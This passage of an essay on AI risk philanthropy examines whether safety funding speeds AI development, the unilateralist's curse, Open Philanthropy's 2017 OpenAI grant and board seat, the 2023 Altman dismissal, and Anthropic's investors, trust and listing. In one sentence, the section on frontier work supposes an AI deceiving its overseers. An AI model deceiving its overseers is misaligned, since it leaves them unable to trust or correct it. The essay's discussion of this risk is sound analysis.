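To answer the argument, optimists who deny that failure is certain have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because merely making accidents rarer postpones the first one and makes it worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is possible, since safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. They add that even if safety kept pace on average, one lapse with a very powerful system could be ruinous. *Cooperating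 against Catastrophe* (2026) raises another problem for optimists. In its model of two competing firms, an all-out race can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

These are good reasons to expect a failure, but they do not make one certain. If the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top with chalk, the decision to give it to her depends on the odds and on how much worse a fall from higher up would be. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are already very pessimistic about AI.

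Another reply is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this relies on the same fallible people, that some damage can't be undone, and that such measures may encourage faster development. But they concede that if someone fixes handles to the rock, the climber may be better off overall, because although she gets higher, she can also grab a handle as she falls. A lot of safety work may be more like handles than chalk. Tools that detect a misbehaving AI, for example, could make companies more willing to use it but also help them shut it down in time.

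The third group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, argue against focusing on the first failure. People might learn from it, the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm, or a catastrophe might be coming anyway, which would still leave smaller disasters worth preventing. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the benefits are speculative, and that AI that seems safe will attract funding and could bring the catastrophe sooner. They answer the point about learning by saying that the same reasoning applies to every later climb.

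That last answer is weak because AI developers, unlike a climber who breaks her leg, may not have to start again after a small accident. They may fix the fault and carry on from where they were. Unless early accidents stop or slow development, withholding safety measures means more accidents on the way to the same level of capability.

The argument also doesn't apply to everything that safety donors fund. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one commenter objected that it overlooks pausing AI development, which would stop systems from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their conclusion. If they are right, donors should shift money from work that makes it easier to keep building AI to efforts to stop building it.

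### Why many donors fund too many risky projects

Even if each donor weighs all this carefully, the group may still fund too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how this happens when any one member can act alone. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and several donors could each pay for it. All of them want to help, but some slightly overestimate its value and others slightly underestimate it. The project goes ahead if even one donor overestimates it enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic donor.

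If each donor has a probability *p* of wrongly approving the project, and *N* donors judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the project's true value is −1 and donors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the project is funded is then about 16% with one donor, about 50% with four, and over 80% with ten.

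The paper's clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, who introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

Many early AI risk donors shared advisers and belonged to the same movement, so they did not judge independently. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one of many independent actors will misjudge a harmful project as good and go ahead with it. Ten donors who trust the same adviser act more like one donor, but they will also all be wrong if the adviser is.

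Donors can reduce the problem by sharing what they know, accepting a majority vote, or setting a higher bar for funding. In one version of the model, a donor acting alone should fund anything with an estimated value above zero, but the bar rises to 0.54 with two donors and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* likewise argues that people who allow for the curse largely escape it. To do this, each donor has to ask why the others said no, which is difficult if they refused privately.

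Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that much progress in history began with people who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also raises the objection from history.

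The objection is especially strong here because AI risk philanthropy was itself a minority project. A vote among philanthropists in 2012 would probably have rejected the whole field. A sensible compromise is for donors to back odd ideas freely when failure would cost only money, but to consult much more widely before doing something that could cause serious harm and is hard to reverse, such as starting a lab.

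### The case for working at the frontier

People who defend work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, usually argue that somebody will build advanced AI whatever safety donors do. If so, it is better to have careful people among the leaders. They can study the strongest models, influence what other companies and governments consider normal, and hold back at the most dangerous moment. Some failures, such as an AI deceiving its overseers, may appear only in systems capable of them, so researchers who stay away from the labs may study the wrong problems.

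Defenders also doubt that safety work speeds up AI development much. They argue that safety researchers are a small part of the field, that most are not trying to make AI more capable, and that companies would have found the most useful methods themselves once they needed them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reject much of this. They think it highly doubtful that a well-meaning organisation could keep a large lead, and say that money spent on racing might reduce risk more if it went to safety research. Many neglected safety problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and researchers can wait for others to build stronger systems and then study those. Waiting works well only if companies open their best models to outsiders instead of keeping them for their own staff.

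Another argument is that earlier progress gives the public earlier notice. People who can use an AI system understand what it does far better than people who have only read warnings, and governments and researchers may start to prepare once they have seen it. A year in which thousands of people work on the problem may be worth more than several years in which a few dozen do, so an advance that prompts more people to prepare could make up for the lost time.

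Holding back may also gain less time than it seems, because chips keep improving and accumulating while researchers wait. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research takes 22.1 months to finish instead of 18. Progress after the delay can also be more sudden. On the other hand, Nielsen warns that well-behaved products may hide dangerous capabilities from the public, in which case people would get notice of the wrong thing. And notice helps only if people act on it before competition makes them reluctant to slow down.

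The last argument is that slower progress also does harm. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it, and Karnofsky gave weight to such benefits in 2016. In the invented example, adding 0.05 percentage points to the risk of human extinction means about 4 million deaths in expectation, in a world of 8 billion people. About 5 million people die each month from all causes. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay means 500,000 more deaths and is well worth it. Someone who expects AI to prevent nearly all of them would reach the opposite conclusion, unless they also counted the future generations that extinction would rule out.

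## The OpenAI grant and board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million ($10 million a year for three years), and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. It has since released ChatGPT and become one of the leading AI companies. People worried about AI risk still argue over whether the grant was a mistake.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave its reasons for the grant on a public page, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including making AI more capable. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week.

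### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

Open Philanthropy expected much more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Its staff wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and was advancing the state of the art. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. Such companies could employ safety researchers and make their field more respectable. On the board, Karnofsky meant to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

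Staff expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. They defended it partly by forecasting that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would fairly likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They were right about OpenAI's importance. Staff also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help them respond to whatever happened.

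Open Philanthropy did not discuss faster AI development as a possible harm on the page. It noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research, but counted this in favor of the grant. It did not ask whether $30 million might lead to powerful AI sooner, or whether a stronger OpenAI might make DeepMind hurry.

That rivalry was one reason OpenAI existed. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that mostly became public through Musk's later lawsuit. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". Open Philanthropy may not have seen these messages, but Karnofsky had written about the danger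 of institutions racing each other ten months before the grant.

The emails do support one of the funder's judgements. OpenAI had launched with a promise to spread AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff believed that OpenAI had moved closer to their view. In a January 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, had told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything helped with recruitment for now.

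Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder had relied largely on its technical advisers in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates. It also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that his closest advisers, who included these two, might form an echo chamber. Disclosing their ties to the grantee let readers judge the problem but did not reduce it.

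### Money or endorsement

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) disagreed with people who thought a board seat was a bargain at 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged. If the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

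Readers replied that OpenAI hardly needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders, plenty of funding and its pick of researchers. One suggested that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice, and charged for the seat so that it could refuse other organisations that wanted one. Another pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion was a pledge rather than money in the bank, so $30 million might matter after all.

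Hoffman answered the last point by arguing that if the grant made OpenAI materially bigger, Open Philanthropy was expanding an organisation he thought increased the risk from AI. If it did not, Open Philanthropy's main contribution was its reputation. He worried less about readers who already followed AI safety than about someone deciding a year later where to put their efforts, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume the funder approved of it. If the other safety groups also depended on Open Philanthropy and kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, that approval would look like a consensus.

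The dilemma leaves out the possibility Open Philanthropy was betting on, that the grant would help OpenAI a little in both ways and Karnofsky's influence would matter more than either. But Hoffman had identified a downside that Open Philanthropy did not discuss, and it was most likely to affect young people in effective altruism who were choosing a career. Later critics say the relationship did lead people to take jobs at OpenAI. Their evidence is mostly what they saw at conferences and on job boards, which can't show how many would have taken those jobs anyway.

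### How much OpenAI needed the grant

The grant looks substantial next to OpenAI's early costs and donations, but trivial next to Microsoft's later investment. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its operating costs, which implies total costs of about $32 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* puts Musk's early donations at $38 million and Microsoft's investment between 2019 and 2023 at $13 billion.

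| Comparison | Amount | Size of the grant beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges when OpenAI launched | $1 billion | 3% |
| Musk's donations | $38 million | 79% |
| OpenAI's costs in 2017 | About $32 million | One year's $10 million was about 31% |
| Microsoft's investment, 2019–2023 | $13 billion | 0.2% |

An insider who later reread the 2016 messages and discussed them with Karnofsky thought the grant had not sped OpenAI up. OpenAI already existed, and the insider saw effectively no chance that it would have failed to get started. Without the grant, it would most likely have raised its next round sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or the other early donors might have given more. By this account, Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but didn't have to.

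Open Philanthropy gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI first asked about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. So the funder seems to have turned a request for safety money into general support with a board seat. Neither account suggests that OpenAI was desperate.

OpenAI also had other possible sources of funding. In November 2015, Musk promised to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors did not provide, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. In September 2016, Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million. But Musk gave only $38 million and left the board in February 2018. Even before he left, money was a problem. In OpenAI's account of the dispute with Musk, his co-founders preferred a for-profit company but would have stayed with a pure nonprofit if it could raise enough. Talks about creating a for-profit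 collapsed in September 2017, six months after the grant, because the co-founders would not give Musk absolute control.

In a discussion with the insider, a sceptic argued that cutting-edge research is too unpredictable for this reasoning. The sceptic compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million per draw, where perhaps one ball in a hundred is a breakthrough that attracts serious investors. At those odds, $30 million alone gives about a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%, and if it could afford 1,000, the grant would make almost no difference. The insider thought this was a bad analogy because investors also respond to a good story and smaller successes.

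The insider is probably close to right about the money. Going without $10 million a year would have hurt OpenAI, but it had a strong team and an obvious way to replace the money, by bringing in investors earlier. That might even have made the company more commercial sooner. If the money changed so little, the case for the grant depends on what Karnofsky did with his board seat.

The grant's possible effect on recruitment is harder to dismiss. One defender of the grant guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI, but acknowledged that most people's estimates were lower. The defender did not think the grant was responsible for most of those careers. If it was responsible for a tenth of the effect, it brought advanced AI forward by about two and a half weeks to three and a half months. That range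 includes the two months at which the grant in the earlier invented example stopped doing good, so even a small influence on recruitment could matter more than the $30 million.

### Who held the seat

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky served from March 2017 until autumn 2021, about a year and a half longer than the three years the grant covered. He was therefore a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and took its first investment from Microsoft, probably the most important governance decisions of his tenure. No public record shows what he argued for or how he voted.

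Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board over a conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival lab. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time, and his name disappeared from its website between October and November 2021.

Helen Toner had joined the board shortly before. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September and described her as an expert on AI policy from Georgetown University. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat, but a reader commenting on the timeline points out that the agreement had covered only three years. Karnofsky could have recommended Toner, but he had no right to impose her.

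Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had ties to the same community. She and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. Loeber could not find out when McCauley became a director, but McCauley later testified that it was in November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Karnofsky was already on the board then.

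Three other directors left in 2023: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in January; Shivon Zilis, who was close to Musk, in March; and former congressman Will Hurd in July. The remaining six directors could not agree on replacements. They were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Loeber thinks the events of that November would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed.

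### The board removes Altman

On 17 November 2023, the other four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Altman returned five days later. Much of the evidence about what happened comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

Sutskever made the main written case against Altman in a 52-page memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he wrote it after D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley asked for supporting screenshots. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought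 Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

Former directors and executives gave similar accounts at the trial. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, Daily Journal reported. Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disagreed with these accusations of dishonesty when Musk's lawyer put them to him, The Mendocino Voice reported.

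There is little evidence that effective altruists fired Altman to slow AI down. Toner (2023) denied it when she resigned, writing that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Her denial was in her own interest, but the memo also supports it, and its author was a founder of OpenAI who had helped build the company's technology.

The board handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever told the lawyers that the process was rushed because the directors had little board experience. He had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people they concerned. One claim was about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through an internal safety board, and he testified that he still did not know whether it had.

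Sutskever also remembered OpenAI's executives warning that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible under the charter of a nonprofit set up for humanity's benefit, but disastrous for keeping the support of several hundred employees. By Sutskever's account, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, which would have left one fewer lab in the race, but practical obstacles ended the talks.

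Employees and investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft's chief executive mediated, and the board relented. Toner and McCauley left the board, VentureBeat reported, while D'Angelo stayed. According to California Insider, Altman has since said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that in practice it didn't quite work, which he called a governance failure of its own kind.

The 2017 grant contributed to all this only if it helped put Toner on the board, and even then her vote may not have been decisive. If her seat had been empty and everyone else had voted the same way, Altman and Brockman would still have been outvoted three to two, though an ally of Altman in her seat would have made the vote a tie. She may also have had influence before the vote, since she and Sutskever had talked about Altman's management problems.

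By 2023, the personal ties that had seemed to make OpenAI's partnership with Open Philanthropy easier in 2017 had also become a liability, because they could be used against the board. In the 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, then about Karnofsky, and then about Karnofsky's wife and Anthropic. She also asked about an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. These links made it easier to accuse Toner of acting for Anthropic or Open Philanthropy, but they do not show that she did.

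### The lawsuit and the new structure

The trial put a good deal of evidence on record but did not settle what it proved. On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury took two hours and did not rule on the merits. The trial also did not test Open Philanthropy's grant, and most of the testimony about the board concerned the years after Karnofsky left.

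OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the deal for a year and secured regular meetings with the company and advance notice of certain changes. Unlike Open Philanthropy, they can check on OpenAI without an invitation from Altman.

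David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought the nonprofit had given up too much. He said that if Musk's version of the facts was right, it had handed over valuable rights in the deals of 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. That reply addressed money, but Open Philanthropy had wanted influence over safety, which a large stake does not guarantee.

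In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers in the 2017 disclosure, joined the nonprofit's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board too, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. He also sits on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI. Someone from Karnofsky's old circle thus has a formal role in OpenAI's safety again, this time without a grant. Christiano had led alignment research at the company until 2021 and then worked on testing AI models for the US government, and either would be reason enough to appoint him.

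### Open Philanthropy's own test

In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed three questions for following up on the grant. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, but it does not appear to have published any of these reviews.

Nobody has publicly named a decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky. The insider says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. By one secondhand account, a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy believed his board seat had led to positive changes that she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI's alignment research is weak evidence of his influence, because Amodei and Christiano already worked there when he arrived.

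Karnofsky's own thinking did change, judging by his 2023 warnings about hype and acceleration, but the release of ChatGPT may explain the change better than his years on the board.

**Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI groups?** It was, and it still is. This is the only question with an easy answer, and it makes the other questions more important because the funder chose a company whose conduct would matter a great deal, for better or worse.

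The shared outlook on AI risk that was supposed to make Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI work did not last. In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leadership as "highly value-aligned with us". By 2021, several of the people it knew best there had left for Anthropic, and in 2023 Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive. Toner was not acting for Open Philanthropy, and her complaint was about honesty and oversight more than AI risk.

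Open Philanthropy set a harder test for renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a new "Superalignment" team, which would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. One supporter of the grant took this as proof that it had paid off. But OpenAI's computing power was growing so fast that the promised amount would soon be a tiny share of the total, and Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, along with another that studied how to prepare for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the second team, told the 2026 jury that she had watched the company become less focused on research and more on products. She thought OpenAI would have difficulty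 achieving its mission without that kind of work.

### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023, before the board crisis. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate matter, because much of it was about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, which he said had brought benefits. His overall verdict is unclear from the published transcript, in which he says he doesn't look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ..."

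His comparison with another company does little to justify the grant if OpenAI would have existed without the $30 million, as the insider maintains. The remaining justification is Karnofsky's part in those early decisions, but he gave no examples.

Critics think he used the seat poorly. In 2022 someone asked him whether OpenAI made people sign agreements not to criticise it, and he said he did not know and had not signed one himself. After such agreements came to light, critics argued that a former director with friends at the company could easily have asked. They also cite Altman's return as proof that the grant brought very little control. One opponent of working inside the labs says he predicted from 2018 that commercial incentives would defeat the strategy.

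A defender replies that the outcome in November 2023 was far from certain. For a few days, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that Altman would stay out, and if he had, nobody would call the board's influence underwhelming. That is fair, since a reasonable bet can lose. But the four directors could not have won by votes alone, because the staff were loyal to Altman and Microsoft had the money and computers to hire them. Open Philanthropy could have foreseen part of this in 2017, when it wrote that it was comfortable with the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of funding. Those sources also meant that OpenAI could do without Open Philanthropy if the two ever disagreed.

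## Money and staff shared with Anthropic

In late 2020 and early 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with a small group of colleagues and started Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Several AI risk donors backed the company, this time by buying shares. Unlike a grant, the shares could earn the donors money if Anthropic did well, and they could then give that money away.

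### The first investors

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. He had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money into it. He got in touch with Dario Amodei immediately after hearing that Amodei was leaving to start a company.

He told Semafor that his general philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". An investor who worries about AI takes the place of an indifferent one and gains some influence over the company. He was still ambivalent about Anthropic. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation", he said, since another competitor might speed everyone up. Instead of joining the board himself, he argued for giving a seat to Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and shared his worries.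 Muehlhauser, who had warned in 2013 that open safety research might help people build AGI, became a director of a company building it.

By the 2023 interview, Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. His Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

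Moskovitz also invested in the first round. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. That figure is presumably the stake's value at the time of the transfer, and it is now well out of date. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion that November, so a stake worth $500 million in February would have been worth nearly $2 billion in November, ignoring sales and dilution.

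Anthropic's largest early investment came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave to AI risk causes. About a year after the first round, FTX paid $500 million for shares without voting rights. FTX then collapsed, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to repay customers. Fortune (2025) reported proceeds of $884 million, though that figure may cover only part of the stake.

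Tallinn has since defended his investment, mainly by arguing that Anthropic's founders would certainly have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better price. But he says they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He thinks it plausible that having "aligned" investors helped them recruit.

If he is right, the donors' money did little to speed up AI. But his account also weakens the case for funding a company to displace investors who don't care about AI risk, because founders who can choose their investors can turn those investors away themselves. The donors added some patience and perhaps a good name, much as Hoffman had argued about OpenAI in 2017.

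Wei Dai, a computer scientist long involved in debates about AI risk, also turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because it would have signalled approval. When someone later pointed out that the shares had gone up about 350-fold, he said he had no regrets, because he had trouble finding people he could fund without fearing they would do more harm than good. Tallinn says the same concern gave him pause, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky around that time. He still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

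He does accept one criticism. Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed roughly the same policy as he has, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. Investors who reason the same way tend to make the same decision, so none of them can fairly excuse it by saying that one investor made no difference.

### Moves from the funder to the lab

Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, but planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board. He said that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that the funder would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its decisions, especially given his wife's job. One reader thought the conflict would be more alarming if he was influencing national policy, because few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky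 replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

By February 2025 he was working at Anthropic. In an interview that July, he said a frontier company could reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to copy, trying out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, and collecting data on what advanced AI can do. He later led a rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models.

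Anthropic announced in 2024 that Muehlhauser was leaving its board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He said he left because the seat conflicted with the funder's policy advocacy. One critic asked what it implied about Anthropic if a director could not also argue for strong regulation. A less sinister explanation is that lawmakers have good reason to discount advice about regulating AI companies from someone who sits on the board of one. His departure reduced the conflict but also removed the person Tallinn had wanted on the board to represent his concerns.

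In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed Karnofsky to Anthropic. He had joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and later led the team that investigated its basic assumptions about AI, including how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

These moves are part of a broader overlap. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco the month before. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

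### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's commercial arm. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the purpose of that status using Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept it, even if they didn't trust him to police public debate. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors out of that position. But the experts Ortutay consulted thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide for itself whether it was benefiting society.

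The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure Anthropic's directors take the mission seriously. It owns a special share that has no economic value but lets it elect four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust's directors a chance to object. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions.

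The trust's links to the donors used to be close. Its early members included Christiano, once an Open Philanthropy adviser, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND. After those two left, three trustees remained:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Zach Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that has received $200 million from Moskovitz and Tuna, by Coacci's figures.

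All three came from the same philanthropic community as the donors, but mostly from its global health side, and the trust had lost its two AI specialists.

Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who was then president of Carnegie, was joining the trust. In August Cuéllar left the trust for a job Anthropic created for him, running its policy work and government relations. That may not be improper, but a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. By late October the trustees were Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Only Shah has an obvious tie to the early donors.

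The trust's majority on the board, which was supposed to let it outvote Anthropic's management, also lapsed for several months. According to Anthropic's announcement, the trust's appointees first outnumbered the other directors when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. One appointee, Jay Kreps, then resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie.

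Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gave its founders a separate source of power. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. Trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have no direct stake in the share price. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

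This is discouraging for donors who want influence over a lab. Four OpenAI directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not keep him out. At Anthropic, the trust would have to elect directors willing to defy the founders, who have more votes and many allies on the staff.

### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The company has also pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which it says will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered to match early employees' donations three to one, and that about half the staff take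 part in donation matching.

Forbes estimated in early 2026 that each founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic. By that estimate, the founders' pledge covers about a tenth of the company. The table shows the pledge's value at three of Anthropic's valuations, ignoring dilution.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Founders' pledge | 5% of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | About $38 billion | $19 billion |
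| May | $965 billion | About $97 billion | $48 billion |
| November | $1.5 trillion | About $151 billion | $75 billion |

These sums far exceed everything the early donors gave, but most of the money may never reach AI safety. The pledges do not require anyone to fund AI safety, many employees prefer global health, and rich people who plan to give often take years to begin. Anthropic has said its fund might help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

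Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI companies' stock market listings, mainly Anthropic's and OpenAI's, would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that spending 10% of this each year would come to about $40 billion. People have also attached that figure to Coefficient, but it covers giving to every cause, from malaria to art museums, and is neither Coefficient's own forecast nor an estimate of what it will receive. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money Coefficient would handle.

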